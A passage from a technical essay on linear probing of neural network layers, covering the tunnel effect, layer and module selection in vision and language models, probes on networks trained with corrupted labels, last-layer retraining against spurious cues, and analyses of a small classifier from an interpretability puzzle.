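Numerical rank measures compression by counting the independent directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. If within-class variance started equal to between-class variance and halved relative to it at each layer, it would fall below this threshold after ten layers. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell across the tunnel layers to about the number of classes. In ResNet-34 it stayed higher, with a brief spike at layer 29.

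Masarczyk and colleagues tested what compression does to other labels by training networks on CIFAR-10 and fitting probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100. These images are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the training set. In most experiments, probes for the new classes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. After that, their accuracy fell along with the numerical rank, while the accuracy of probes for the training label stayed level or improved slightly. Compression would explain this pattern, but any two quantities that decline with depth will be correlated.

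When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values, the network performed much worse, even though the classes were already separable before the tunnel. A successful probe on a middle layer shows that a new readout could work there, but the network's own readout still depends on the layers in between.

Networks that learned more classes had shorter tunnels, and their accuracy on new classes fell at a later layer. This makes sense because a network with more classes has to preserve more differences. The effect varied in size. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset, ResNet-34's tunnel began at layer 9 when the network learned five classes and at layer 17 when it learned all ten. On CIFAR-100, going from 30 classes to 100 moved the start of the tunnel by only one layer.

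### When late layers compress less

All of these experiments used small images, 32 pixels on each side. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested a wider range of conditions with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They trained most of the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and probed each one on eight other datasets. Their main measure was the share of accuracy that survives to the last hidden layer:

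retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer).

This measure uses the new labels directly, and it can give a different layer from the 95 per cent rule. In a 17-layer version of VGG trained on small images, accuracy on other datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training label did not reach 95 per cent of its final accuracy until layer 14. For the same architecture trained on images 224 pixels on each side, the fall began at layer 13.

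Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, a form of data augmentation, also raised the average share retained, from 64.26 to 78.41 per cent. In a statistical model of all the results, the number of training classes had the largest effect on this measure, followed by augmentation. Harun and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping the total at 10,000 images, which separates the effect of more classes from that of more data. The size of the network relative to its training set, which Masarczyk and colleagues had emphasised, had only a minor effect.

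Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80 per cent and only 4 retained at least 95 per cent. But many of them had learned from small images or without augmentation, so these figures are weak evidence of how common tunnels are in practice. Harun and colleagues tested widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found a tunnel only in ResNet-50. Probe accuracy for labels outside the training task therefore does not always peak early. For instance, Nguyen and Kornblith's probes for subclasses improved almost all the way through their ImageNet networks.

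### Large pretrained models

Developers now often train one large model on a general task, such as predicting the next word, and reuse its activations for many other purposes. Almost every label a researcher might probe for in such a model differs from the training label.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying, grouping and comparing texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often about halfway through. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the model's training task.

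In four of the five vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested on ImageNet, by contrast, probe accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer. The fifth, which peaked in the middle, is trained to predict an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts text, so they concluded that this type of training causes the peak.

A larger study suggests that the choice of test images also mattered. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 probes to 15 vision models and 9 language models. On Quickdraw, a set of rough doodles, intermediate layers clearly beat the last one in all four families of vision models, including two that Skean and colleagues had found to improve steadily with depth on ImageNet. The images these models learn from are much more like ImageNet photographs than like doodles.

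Odonnat and colleagues also controlled how much the test images differed from the training images. They fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the corruption became more severe, the best layer to probe moved earlier in the network and its advantage over the last layer grew.

Another of their experiments gives the most direct evidence that a network's training labels affect how probe accuracy varies with depth. They took a vision transformer trained on a very large version of ImageNet and probed it on four datasets. For strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, intermediate layers did best. When they trained the network further on each dataset's own labels and refitted the probes, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. The architecture, images and probe labels were the same in both cases, but the network had now been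 trained to output those labels.

### Which part of a block to probe

A transformer is a series of blocks, and most depth profiles have one point per block. The model holds one activation for each token, and in a vision transformer the tokens are image patches. Within a block, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a feedforward module then processes each token separately. The feedforward module usually widens the activation, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. The block adds each module's output to a running total called the residual stream, which researchers usually probe.

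Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places in every block and compared them with the residual stream after the last block. In vision models, the wide part of the feedforward module, just after the nonlinear function, was the best place in 64.8 per cent of 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9 per cent for the residual stream. Choosing the best block but still probing the residual stream achieved 31.9 per cent of the gain available from choosing both the block and the place within it. Always probing the wide part of the last block achieved 41.9 per cent of that gain without any search, but it lowered average accuracy from 61.8 to 55.2 per cent in the smallest supervised vision transformer.

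The wide part also gives the probe more inputs, often four times as many, which might explain its advantage. As a control, Odonnat and colleagues probed the equally wide activation just before the nonlinear function, which did worse than the residual stream. The number of inputs alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage, but the number of independent dimensions still might. The activation before the nonlinear function is a linear function of a narrower one, so widening adds no independent dimensions. The nonlinear function can add them, and a ReLU layer can do so even with random weights. Comparing the result with a feedforward module of random weights would show how much of the advantage comes from training.

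In language models, probes usually worked best on the output of the normalisation step before the feedforward module. This step rescales each token's activation, and it plausibly helps because it stops a few tokens with very large activations from dominating the average over the text. Always probing this point 60 per cent of the way through the network raised average accuracy by 2.44 points. Probing the residual stream at the same depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, so depth alone contributed little.

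### How to combine the tokens

The position of the peak also depends on how the researcher turns the activations of many tokens into one list of numbers. One option is mean pooling, which averages them. Another is to use the activations of a single token, such as the CLS token, which some models put at the start of a text and use to summarize it.

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layer to probe in 617 runs with 25 text models. About half the runs used a linear probe and half a small neural network. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1 per cent of runs with mean pooling, and in the last third in 66.8 per cent of runs with the CLS token.

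The CLS token starts out identical for every text and becomes informative only in later layers, like the equals sign in Kvinge and colleagues' transformers. The average of all the tokens reflects which words the text contains even in the earliest layers, and those words are often enough to identify a topic or a mood.

The comparison mixes differences in pooling method and task type, because all the mean-pooled runs were classification tasks, while the CLS runs also included tasks such as comparing two sentences. But the classification runs alone show the same pattern. When the probe read a single token, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 23 per cent of runs and in the last third in 67 per cent. With mean pooling, the figures were 61 and 29 per cent.

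For classification, the choice between mean pooling and the CLS token affected accuracy more than depth usually does. In 107 matched comparisons, with each method at its best layer, mean pooling beat the CLS token by an average of 8.3 points.

### Why the reported gains differ

Batra and colleagues found that the best layer beat the last by only 3.00 points on average in encoders, which read a whole text at once. Their averages for decoders, which see only the preceding text, and encoder-decoders, which combine the two designs, cover a range similar to the gains of up to 16 per cent, so the small encoder figure may not conflict with those gains.

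| Study | Models | What the researchers chose | Average gain over the last layer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Language models | Layer | 2 to 16 |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Four vision models of equal size | Layer and module | 1.7 to 4.4 |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Nine language models | Layer and module | 2.0 to 4.1 |
| Batra and colleagues | Encoders | Layer | 3.0 |
| Batra and colleagues | Encoder-decoders | Layer | 12.4 |
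| Batra and colleagues | Decoders | Layer | 1.6 |

The tasks also differ. Of the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used, 19 involve grouping texts, ranking them or judging their similarity. The benchmark usually scores such tasks from the distances between activations, without fitting a probe. These distances largely leave out differences along directions with little variation, so compression in the last layer should hurt these tasks more than tasks scored with a probe. Batra and colleagues found an average gain of 11.1 points for sentence similarity and 1.2 for multiple-choice questions. They tested decoders only on multiple-choice questions, which may explain why the gain for decoders looks so small.

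The possible gain from a better location also depends on how accurate the probe already is at the last layer. A probe that is 99 per cent accurate there can gain at most one percentage point. Odonnat and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between a dataset's difficulty and the gain from a better location, but they defined difficulty as the average error at the last layer, so some of this correlation follows from the definition. The corruption experiment is better evidence that distance from the training data matters, because the best depth also moved.

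A linear probe on a modern model will probably gain a few points, or almost nothing when the label and inputs resemble those of the training task. Gains of ten points or more do occur, mainly when the last layer suits the new task poorly or when the score depends on raw distances.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

The gains in the table are all biased upward, because the researchers compared the last layer with whichever layer scored highest on the evaluation data. The highest score is more likely than the others to include good luck.

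Suppose that L layers are all equally good, each with true accuracy p, and that the test set has n examples. The best layer will then appear to beat the last one by about

m_L × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ),

where m_L is the expected maximum of L independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' random errors. For 12 layers, m_L is about 1.63. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the apparent gain is 2.1 points if the errors are independent. It is about 1 point if their correlation is 0.75, which is more realistic because every layer faces the same test examples.

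Searching more places increases the bias. A vision transformer with 24 blocks has 192 places of the kind Odonnat and colleagues probed, which raises m_L to about 2.73. Because of this bias, they call their gains "oracle" gains and treat them as upper bounds. For the doodles, with 34,500 test images, luck could account for at most about 0.7 points even if the errors were independent. The four vision models in the table gained between 4.1 and 8.4 points, so the doodle result is secure. For a set of 1,880 texture photographs, luck could account for up to about 2.5 points, and the gains were between 0.6 and 2.6, so they could be mostly noise.

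Choosing the layer on a validation set and reporting its accuracy on separate test data makes the reported accuracy fair, but the location of the best layer can still be unstable. In Batra and colleagues' tests of decoders with the CLS token, the best layer was in the first third of the network less than half the time, but some layer in the first third always came within one point of the best. When layers score this closely, it makes more sense to report their range than to name a single best one.

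### Choosing a layer without labels

Choosing a layer by validation requires labels and a probe for every candidate layer. Label-free methods measure only how the activations are arranged. Skean and colleagues found that several such measures correlated strongly with a layer's performance, and Batra and colleagues built a rule for selecting layers, the Stable Geometry Index.

The index includes effective rank, which describes how many directions the activations use. To calculate it, the researcher divides the singular values of the activations, which measure their spread along independent directions, by their sum to get shares πᵢ. The effective rank is exp(−Σ πᵢ log πᵢ), which equals k when there are k equal shares. A layer also scores higher if its singular values depart from a smooth power law, if it has no extremely weak directions, and if its activations spread out locally in many dimensions.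 The index slightly favours layers about 80 per cent of the way through the network.

Across 383 tests of encoders, the layer chosen by the index beat the last layer by an average of 1.20 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). Always choosing the best layer would have gained 3.00 points, so the index achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement. It picked one of the three best layers in 51.7 per cent of tests, while the last layer was among those three in 38.9 per cent. Effective rank alone gained 0.45 points. The benefit was close to zero for decoders and multiple-choice questions.

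The 1.20-point gain is in one respect better evidence than the 3.00-point gain, because the index never uses the test labels to choose a layer. Batra and colleagues compared versions of the index's formula on the same 383 tests, so it may fit those tests slightly too well. However, the average gains ranged from 0.89 to 5.11 points on four larger models outside the original set.

A researcher who has some labels can use them to choose layers without using the test set. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, select several layers with a small labelled sample from the training data. Their method adds one layer at a time, favouring layers that explain what the earlier ones missed, and then combines them.

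## Hidden layers that are more accurate than the network's own output

A network's last hidden layer contains at least as much information about the right answer as its output does, so a different readout of that layer might get more answers right. The gain is usually small on ordinary test data, because training has already fitted the original readout to the task. It can be much larger when many of the training labels are wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data.

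### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Large networks can memorise a training set even when many of its labels are random, but they then do badly on new images with correct labels. Alain and Bengio avoided probing such networks because they expected the results to be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) did probe them, in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*.

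They gave each training label a fixed probability, called the corruption degree, of being replaced by one drawn at random from all the classes. The random label is sometimes the correct one, so with ten classes a corruption degree of 80 per cent makes 72 per cent of the labels wrong. They trained the networks for up to 500 epochs without the usual safeguards against overfitting, and most eventually reproduced at least 99 per cent of the corrupted labels.

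Their probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier, uses only the corrupted labels. For a single layer, it works as follows:

1. Record the activation for every training image, and group the activations by corrupted label.
2. Add the negative of each activation to its group, so that every group is centred on the origin.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, to each group. Keep enough directions to cover 99 per cent of the variance. These directions span a flat subspace for each class.
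4. Project a test image's activation onto each subspace, and measure the angle between the activation and its projection.
5. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

The table shows percentage accuracy on test images with correct labels. The first number is for the network's output and the second is for the probe on its best layer.

| Network and dataset | 20% corruption | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
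| Fully connected, MNIST | 87 → 97 | 73 → 96 | 54 → 95 | 32 → 83 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 78 → 84 | 61 → 82 | 43 → 80 | 26 → 74 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67 → 67 | 52 → 62 | 34 → 58 | 20 → 44 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28 → 38 | 21 → 31 | 10 → 16 | 3 → 5 |

Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test images, but gains of 20 or 50 points on test sets of 10,000 images are too large to be due to luck. The best layer was usually one of the widest. In the fully connected network, the late layers, with 2,048 units each, did well even at 80 per cent corruption. In ResNet-18, the best layers were the earliest, with 16,384 units.

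The probe also recovered true labels for images whose wrong labels the network had memorised. At 40 per cent corruption, 36 per cent of the MNIST training images had wrong labels, yet a probe on the fully connected network's 512-unit layer gave the true label for more than 90 per cent of all training images. It must therefore have corrected the labels of at least 26 per cent of the training images. Probes on later layers often reproduced the wrong labels. At 80 per cent corruption, the probe on the layer that worked best for new images corrected only about 8 per cent of the wrong training labels.

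### Why wrong labels can still point the right way

Random labelling errors largely cancel out in an average. Suppose there are K equally common classes and the corruption degree is p. Among the images labelled "3", a share 1 − p + p/K really are 3s, and each of the other digits makes up a share p/K. With ten digits and 80 per cent corruption, 28 per cent of these images are 3s and each of the other nine digits makes up 8 per cent.

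If the corrupted labels have no effect on the activations themselves, the average activation of the images labelled c is

m_c = (1 − p) μ_c + p μ,

where μ_c is the average for the true class and μ is the average over all images. Corruption pulls every class average towards the same point without changing its direction from that point. At 80 per cent corruption the averages are a fifth as far apart as before, but in the same arrangement. At 100 per cent they coincide, and the probe's advantage over the network's output disappears too.

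A network trained until it fits every label also fits the wrong ones, but a method that compares new images with class averages can work well even when most labels are wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested one that picks the class whose average activation is closest in direction to the image's own. On the convolutional networks, it was generally more accurate than both the angle probe and logistic regression.

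In an untrained network, the formula is exact apart from sampling error, because the network's weights cannot depend on the labels. Training makes the formula less accurate by pulling together images that share a label, even when the label is wrong.

### The same probe before any training

This explanation implies that the probe should work on a network with random weights, and it does. Before training, the networks' outputs are no more accurate than chance, while the probe is well above chance. Except at low corruption, the probe on an untrained network is more accurate than the trained network's output.

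The probe usually still scored higher on some layer of the trained network than on the untrained network, so training helped. The largest gain in the table for the fully connected network, from 32 to 83 per cent, is an exception. The same probe scored even higher on an untrained version of that network, so the gain is not evidence that the network learned to recognise digits while memorising wrong labels.

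ResNet-18 is an even clearer case. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) followed the probe's accuracy throughout training in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. When more of the labels were corrupted, the probe on the early 16,384-dimensional layers started out more accurate than the network's output ever became. Its accuracy then barely changed on the first of these layers and rose only slightly on the next. The probe seems to be a better way to learn from noisy labels than training the whole network, and most of its success on these layers has little to do with what the network learned.

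If the researcher uses the true labels to build the subspaces, the probe works even when the network was trained with 100 per cent label corruption. It reached 95 per cent accuracy on the last hidden layer of the fully connected MNIST network, though a linear probe on the raw pixels already gets about 92 per cent. The comparison with an untrained network, whose weights are random, is more informative. With true labels, at least one trained layer beat the untrained network in every model tested, so memorising corrupted labels had not destroyed the useful structure and had often added to it.

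### From a quadratic probe to a linear one

The angle probe is more flexible than a linear probe. Let p₁, …, p_k be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of class c. The squared length of the activation's projection onto that subspace is

q_c(h) = (h·p₁)² + … + (h·p_k)².

The cosine of the angle is √q_c(h) divided by the length of h. That length is the same for every class, so the class with the largest q_c(h) always has the smallest angle. Because q_c(h) is a sum of squares, the probe is a quadratic classifier. Its decision boundaries can be curved, and it always gives h and −h the same label.

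To test whether the gains depended on this flexibility, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear alternative. For each class c, it uses a single vector v_c, which is the class's first principal direction, reversed if the class's activations lie mostly on the negative side. It predicts the class with the largest v_c·h.

The linear probe often beat the quadratic one, especially at high corruption, so the gains don't generally depend on curved boundaries. The early layers of ResNet-18 were again an exception, where the quadratic probe was far more accurate. The linear probe also gives better evidence of learning. On the best layer of each network, it was more accurate after training than before in every reported comparison except AlexNet on a reduced version of ImageNet at 80 per cent corruption.

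Ordinary logistic regression did worse than both on many layers. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one layer fell during training along with the accuracy of the output. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this is because logistic regression, like the network, is trained to fit the corrupted labels. The vectors v_c summarise each group without being optimised to match every training label.

### Passing the gain to the network

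The linear probe has the same form as the network's readout, so its vectors can replace the readout's weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy made each vector v_c a row of W and set the constants b to zero. The edited network then makes the same predictions as the probe on the last hidden layer, without further training.

In most networks, this edit immediately raised test accuracy in the later epochs of training. A better linear readout could therefore be built from the same corrupted labels, even though training had not produced it. In several examples, the edited network's accuracy on the corrupted training set dropped to roughly the share of labels that were correct, as expected if it had stopped reproducing the wrong ones. The edit did not help ResNet-18 in the same way, and at lower corruption it made the network worse. No probe on that network's late layers did better than its output, and the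 edit cannot use the early layers.

Most of the accuracy gap between probe and output appears because the output gets worse. Both usually improve in the first few epochs. The output's accuracy then peaks and falls as the network memorises the wrong labels, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers falls less and levels off. Stopping training early avoids much of this decline. Even with 80 per cent label corruption, the fully connected MNIST network's output accuracy peaked above 90 per cent, higher than the angle probe's 83 per cent at the end of training.

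The edit also doesn't last if ordinary training resumes. When Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks at epoch 40 and trained them for another 60 epochs, accuracy often fell again, though usually not as far as without the edit. One network ended up less accurate than if they had not edited it. They ran each of these experiments only once.

### Retraining only the readout

A readout can also go wrong when every training label is correct. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can use the background to guess the type of bird. The rarest of the four combinations of bird and background accounts for only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

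Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which the background always matched the bird. The network was only 38.4 per cent accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy for the worse of the two bird types was 94 per cent, so the network could evidently recognise the birds. Its logits for a whole picture were close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh the bird.

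Their remedy is to freeze the hidden layers and replace the readout with a new one, fitted by logistic regression. They fit it on held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, such as each combination of bird and background. The table gives the percentage accuracies before and after this change.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
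| Blond or not blond (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic or neutral comment | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Average accuracy fell in every case, because the averages weight each group by how common it was in the training data, where the old cue was usually right. Whether the new readout is "more accurate" therefore depends on which groups someone cares about. The new readout also had balanced examples in which the cue was useless, which neither the old readout nor Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes had.

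Some of the improvement may come from balancing the classes rather than from removing the cue. Only about 15 per cent of the CelebA faces are blond, so balancing the data also makes a readout more likely to predict "blond". In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that retraining could work surprisingly well without group labels, and that class balancing alone sometimes produced a significant gain. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu also avoids group labels, by giving more weight to examples on which the original network does poorly.

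The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it could have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify. In the training pictures, either half alone predicted the label perfectly. On test pictures whose halves disagreed, the networks followed the top half and scored 0 per cent in the worst group. A new readout could still classify the bottom half well when it showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, but not when it showed a car or truck. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks are less likely to keep a property that is harder to extract. When the top half matched the label in only 99 per cent of training pictures, a new readout could classify the cars and trucks well too.

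### Using an earlier layer

A new readout can use any hidden layer, not just the last. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear probes to every layer of frozen networks and tested them on shifted data. They trained the probes on the original, unbalanced training set in one design and on examples of the shifted data in the other. For the datasets below, the shifted data had balanced groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several misleading cues.

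| Dataset | Original data: last hidden layer | Original data: best earlier layer | Balanced data: last hidden layer | Balanced data: best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

Probes trained on balanced data do almost as well on the last hidden layer as on the best earlier one, so the last layer still contains most of the information needed. Probes on the last layer do much worse when trained only on the original data. In these tests, an earlier layer does better mainly because probes learn a better solution from the original data there, and much less because the layer holds more information.

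Uselis and Oh attribute the advantage to stability. For each group, such as blond men, they compared the average squared distance between training and test activations with the average among training activations:

sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|.

For rare groups, the distance between training and test examples was largest at the last hidden layer. Uselis and Oh interpret this distance as sensitivity to the shift in the data, but in these datasets the shift changes how common each group is, while blond men in the test set should look much like blond men in the training set. A large distance within one group therefore suggests that the network has memorised its few training examples. They also mention memorisation as a likely reason the last layer does badly. It would also explain why refitting the readout on the same images helps so little, since memorised examples no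 longer provide evidence that the background is unreliable.

Earlier layers also helped with noisy and blurred images, where each class looks different from before. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with probes trained on other corrupted images, the last four layers of a ResNet-18 gave these accuracies:

| Layer | Units | All units | 512 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
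| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 (last hidden layer) | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

The last column controls for the layers' different widths. This shrinks layer 5's lead over the last layer from 4.4 points to 1.5, so width explains most of that lead, but it explains little of layer 6's lead.

On unshifted images, the last hidden layer was usually the best or close to it. Choosing an earlier layer required labelled examples of the shifted data, even when the probes were trained only on the original data. For four variants of ImageNet, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the test images themselves, so some of the average gains, which ranged from 0.34 to about 2 points, could be luck.

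### Hidden signs of a wrong answer in language models

In language models, researchers usually ask whether the hidden layers show that an answer is wrong. A probe that detects wrong answers could help someone choose among several answers from the same model, but it doesn't supply a better answer itself.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, froze several language models and recorded their activations at the end of each answer. They trained a small neural network on one layer's activations at a time to tell correct answers from false ones. The middle layers consistently gave the highest AUC, but the best layer varied considerably between models and datasets.

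Where in the text the probe is applied also matters. Before the model answers, its activation is the same whichever answer it goes on to give, so a probe there can at most tell hard questions from easy ones. A probe at the end of the answer could still rely on the question's difficulty. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would rule this out. Wang and colleagues got better results at the end of the answer's first sentence than at the very end, because models often repeat themselves or drift off the subject later.

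They also proposed a way to choose the layer without labels, using intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby activations differ. To estimate it, they divide each activation's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions this ratio μ has density d·μ^−(d+1), so ratios close to 1 indicate many dimensions. The intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the middle layers, and often has a second, higher peak near the output. Choosing the layer at the first substantial peak usually gave the best layer or one close to it, while effective rank and five other measures were unreliable.

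A layer or probe that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another. Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that error detectors trained on one dataset failed to generalise to others, which suggests that the detectors did not rely on a universal signal of truth. The researchers also found models that consistently gave a wrong answer even though their activations encoded the right one.

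## What a linear probe misses, and whether the network uses what it finds

A linear probe can miss a property that the network uses, because later layers can compute nonlinear functions of an activation and the probe computes only a weighted sum. It can also find a property that the network doesn't use. One small classifier, built as a puzzle, is a good case for studying both problems because several people have analyzed it in detail.

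### The BlueDot classifier

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a small text classifier in *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* and invited people to work out how it represents information. The classifier makes eight yes-or-no predictions about a short text. Six are for whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, one is for whether it is a question, and one is for its sentiment. A frozen sentence encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer ReLU network turns those into eight probabilities. Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't have to add up to one, so "Should I eat pizza?" can be classified both as a question and as mentioning food.

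BlueDot told solvers that at one 64-unit layer, which it calls layer L, seven of the features each have a single direction and one does not. One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe for each feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing, while the neural network probe reached 0.987.

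Even without the second probe, it would be clear that layer L contains, in some form, the information that the linear probe missed. The classifier answers correctly about countries more than 95 per cent of the time using only layer L, and by the data-processing inequality, its answer can't contain information about countries that layer L lacks. Researchers who probe for latent variables don't have this guarantee, because they can't tell from the output whether the network has the information at all.

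### Working out the shape

The solver first tested whether "country" was a logical combination of two other features. If it were true exactly when a text mentioned either a food or a person but not both, a linear probe would fail for the same reason as on XOR. The solver tried "and", "or" and "exclusive or" for all 21 pairs of the other features. The best match with the country labels was 51.2 per cent, which is chance level because about half the texts mention a country. This didn't rule out combinations of three or more features, but made a geometric explanation more likely.

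Two simple geometric explanations were also inadequate. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right 49.5 per cent of the time. Activation length separated the classes better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tend to have shorter activations. Distance from some centre therefore seemed to matter, but more in some directions than in others.

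A quadratic probe can represent this kind of pattern. Its score is

s(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b,

where A is a symmetric table of weights for the squares and products of the activation's coordinates. With 64 units there are 2,080 squares and products, so the solver first reduced the activations to the eight directions along which they vary most, which leaves 36. The quadratic probe then had an AUC of 0.973. With only two directions it reached 0.86, and with about twelve it levelled off at 0.99.

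The table A also describes the shape of the boundary. Any symmetric table can be broken down into perpendicular axes qᵢ, each with a number λᵢ called its eigenvalue, so that

hᵀAh = λ₁(q₁·h)² + λ₂(q₂·h)² + …

A negative eigenvalue means that the score for "country" falls as the activation moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. The boundary is a closed surface like a stretched ball if all the eigenvalues have the same sign, and more like a saddle if the signs are mixed. The solver found seven negative eigenvalues (−8.47, −2.58 and five between −0.93 and −0.07) and one positive eigenvalue of 0.70.

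The first eigenvalue is more than three times the size of the next, which suggests that the first axis contributes most of the signal. But an axis with a large eigenvalue contributes little if the activations hardly vary along it, so the solver tested the first axis separately and got an AUC of 0.944.

This axis was close to the direction that the linear probe used for "food". The cosine of the angle between them was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The squared position on the food axis predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The two features were not correlated in the data, since the four combinations of food and country occurred 368, 386, 381 and 365 times. The layer therefore stores two independent features on nearly the same axis, with the sign of the position indicating food and its closeness to zero indicating a country.

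A simplified version with round numbers shows why the linear probe fails:

| Text mentions | Position on the food axis |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3 |
| A country only | −1 |
| A food and a country | 1 |
| A food only | 3 |

A threshold at 0 separates the texts with food from those without. For "country", any score that rises or falls steadily along this axis ranks a random country text above a random other text exactly half the time, an AUC of 0.5. A threshold at 2 still classifies three of the four groups correctly, as a linear classifier can also do for XOR.

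### One axis or a plane?

A second solver reached a different description with a bottleneck probe. A learned linear map reduces the 64 numbers to k, and a small neural network then predicts the label from those k numbers alone. If accuracy stays high when k is small, the relevant structure fits in k dimensions. The solver measured 94.7 per cent accuracy with one dimension and 97.3 per cent with two, compared with 96.7 per cent for a probe on all 64 units.

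The learned map can stretch and skew the plane, so before plotting, the solver corrected it to make distances comparable in every direction. In the corrected plane, country texts lay in four small clumps near the centre, and the other texts lay further out. Direction from the centre predicted food with 98.3 per cent accuracy and sentiment with 98.0 per cent, but country with only 46.3 per cent.

These accounts largely agree. The first solver found a segment in the middle of the food axis, which is how a disc looks from the edge. The second eigenvalue, −2.58, also fits a plane in which distance along another axis counts against "country", though less strongly. The second solver placed activations at many points in the plane and ran the rest of the classifier on them. The classifier answered "country" inside an ellipse rather than a circle, as expected if one axis matters more than the other.

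The food axis summarizes the information about countries well, but the first solver was wrong to conclude that all of it lies on this axis. Going from one dimension to two cut the bottleneck probe's errors roughly in half, from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent.

A third solver described the layer as an XOR between country and food. The first solver had found no XOR, but that search compared only the labels. In the simplified example, mentioning a country raises a text's position from −3 to −1 if there is no food and lowers it from 3 to 1 if there is. When the third solver multiplied the position by the sign of the food feature, mentioning a country always moved the result in the same direction, and a linear probe reached 93 per cent accuracy.

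### How the ReLU deletes one copy and the next layer builds another

The third solver used linear probes to decode "country" and measured accuracies of 99 per cent in the layer before layer L, 43 per cent in layer L and 96 per cent in the layer after. The drop from 99 to 43 per cent happens at a single ReLU.

Just before this ReLU, layer L contains two copies of the feature, one linear and one based on distance from the centre. The second solver found that 53 of the 64 units held almost all of the linear copy. Linear probes were 98.1 per cent accurate on these units and 47.6 per cent accurate on the other 11. But the 53 units were negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU set them to zero and the linear copy disappeared. The distance-based copy survived, since distance from the centre predicted "country" with 93.1 per cent accuracy before the ReLU and 94.8 per cent after it.

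The ReLU therefore didn't create the curved code. The step just before it is linear, and a linear map can only rotate, stretch or flatten what is already there, so both copies must have existed in the previous layer.

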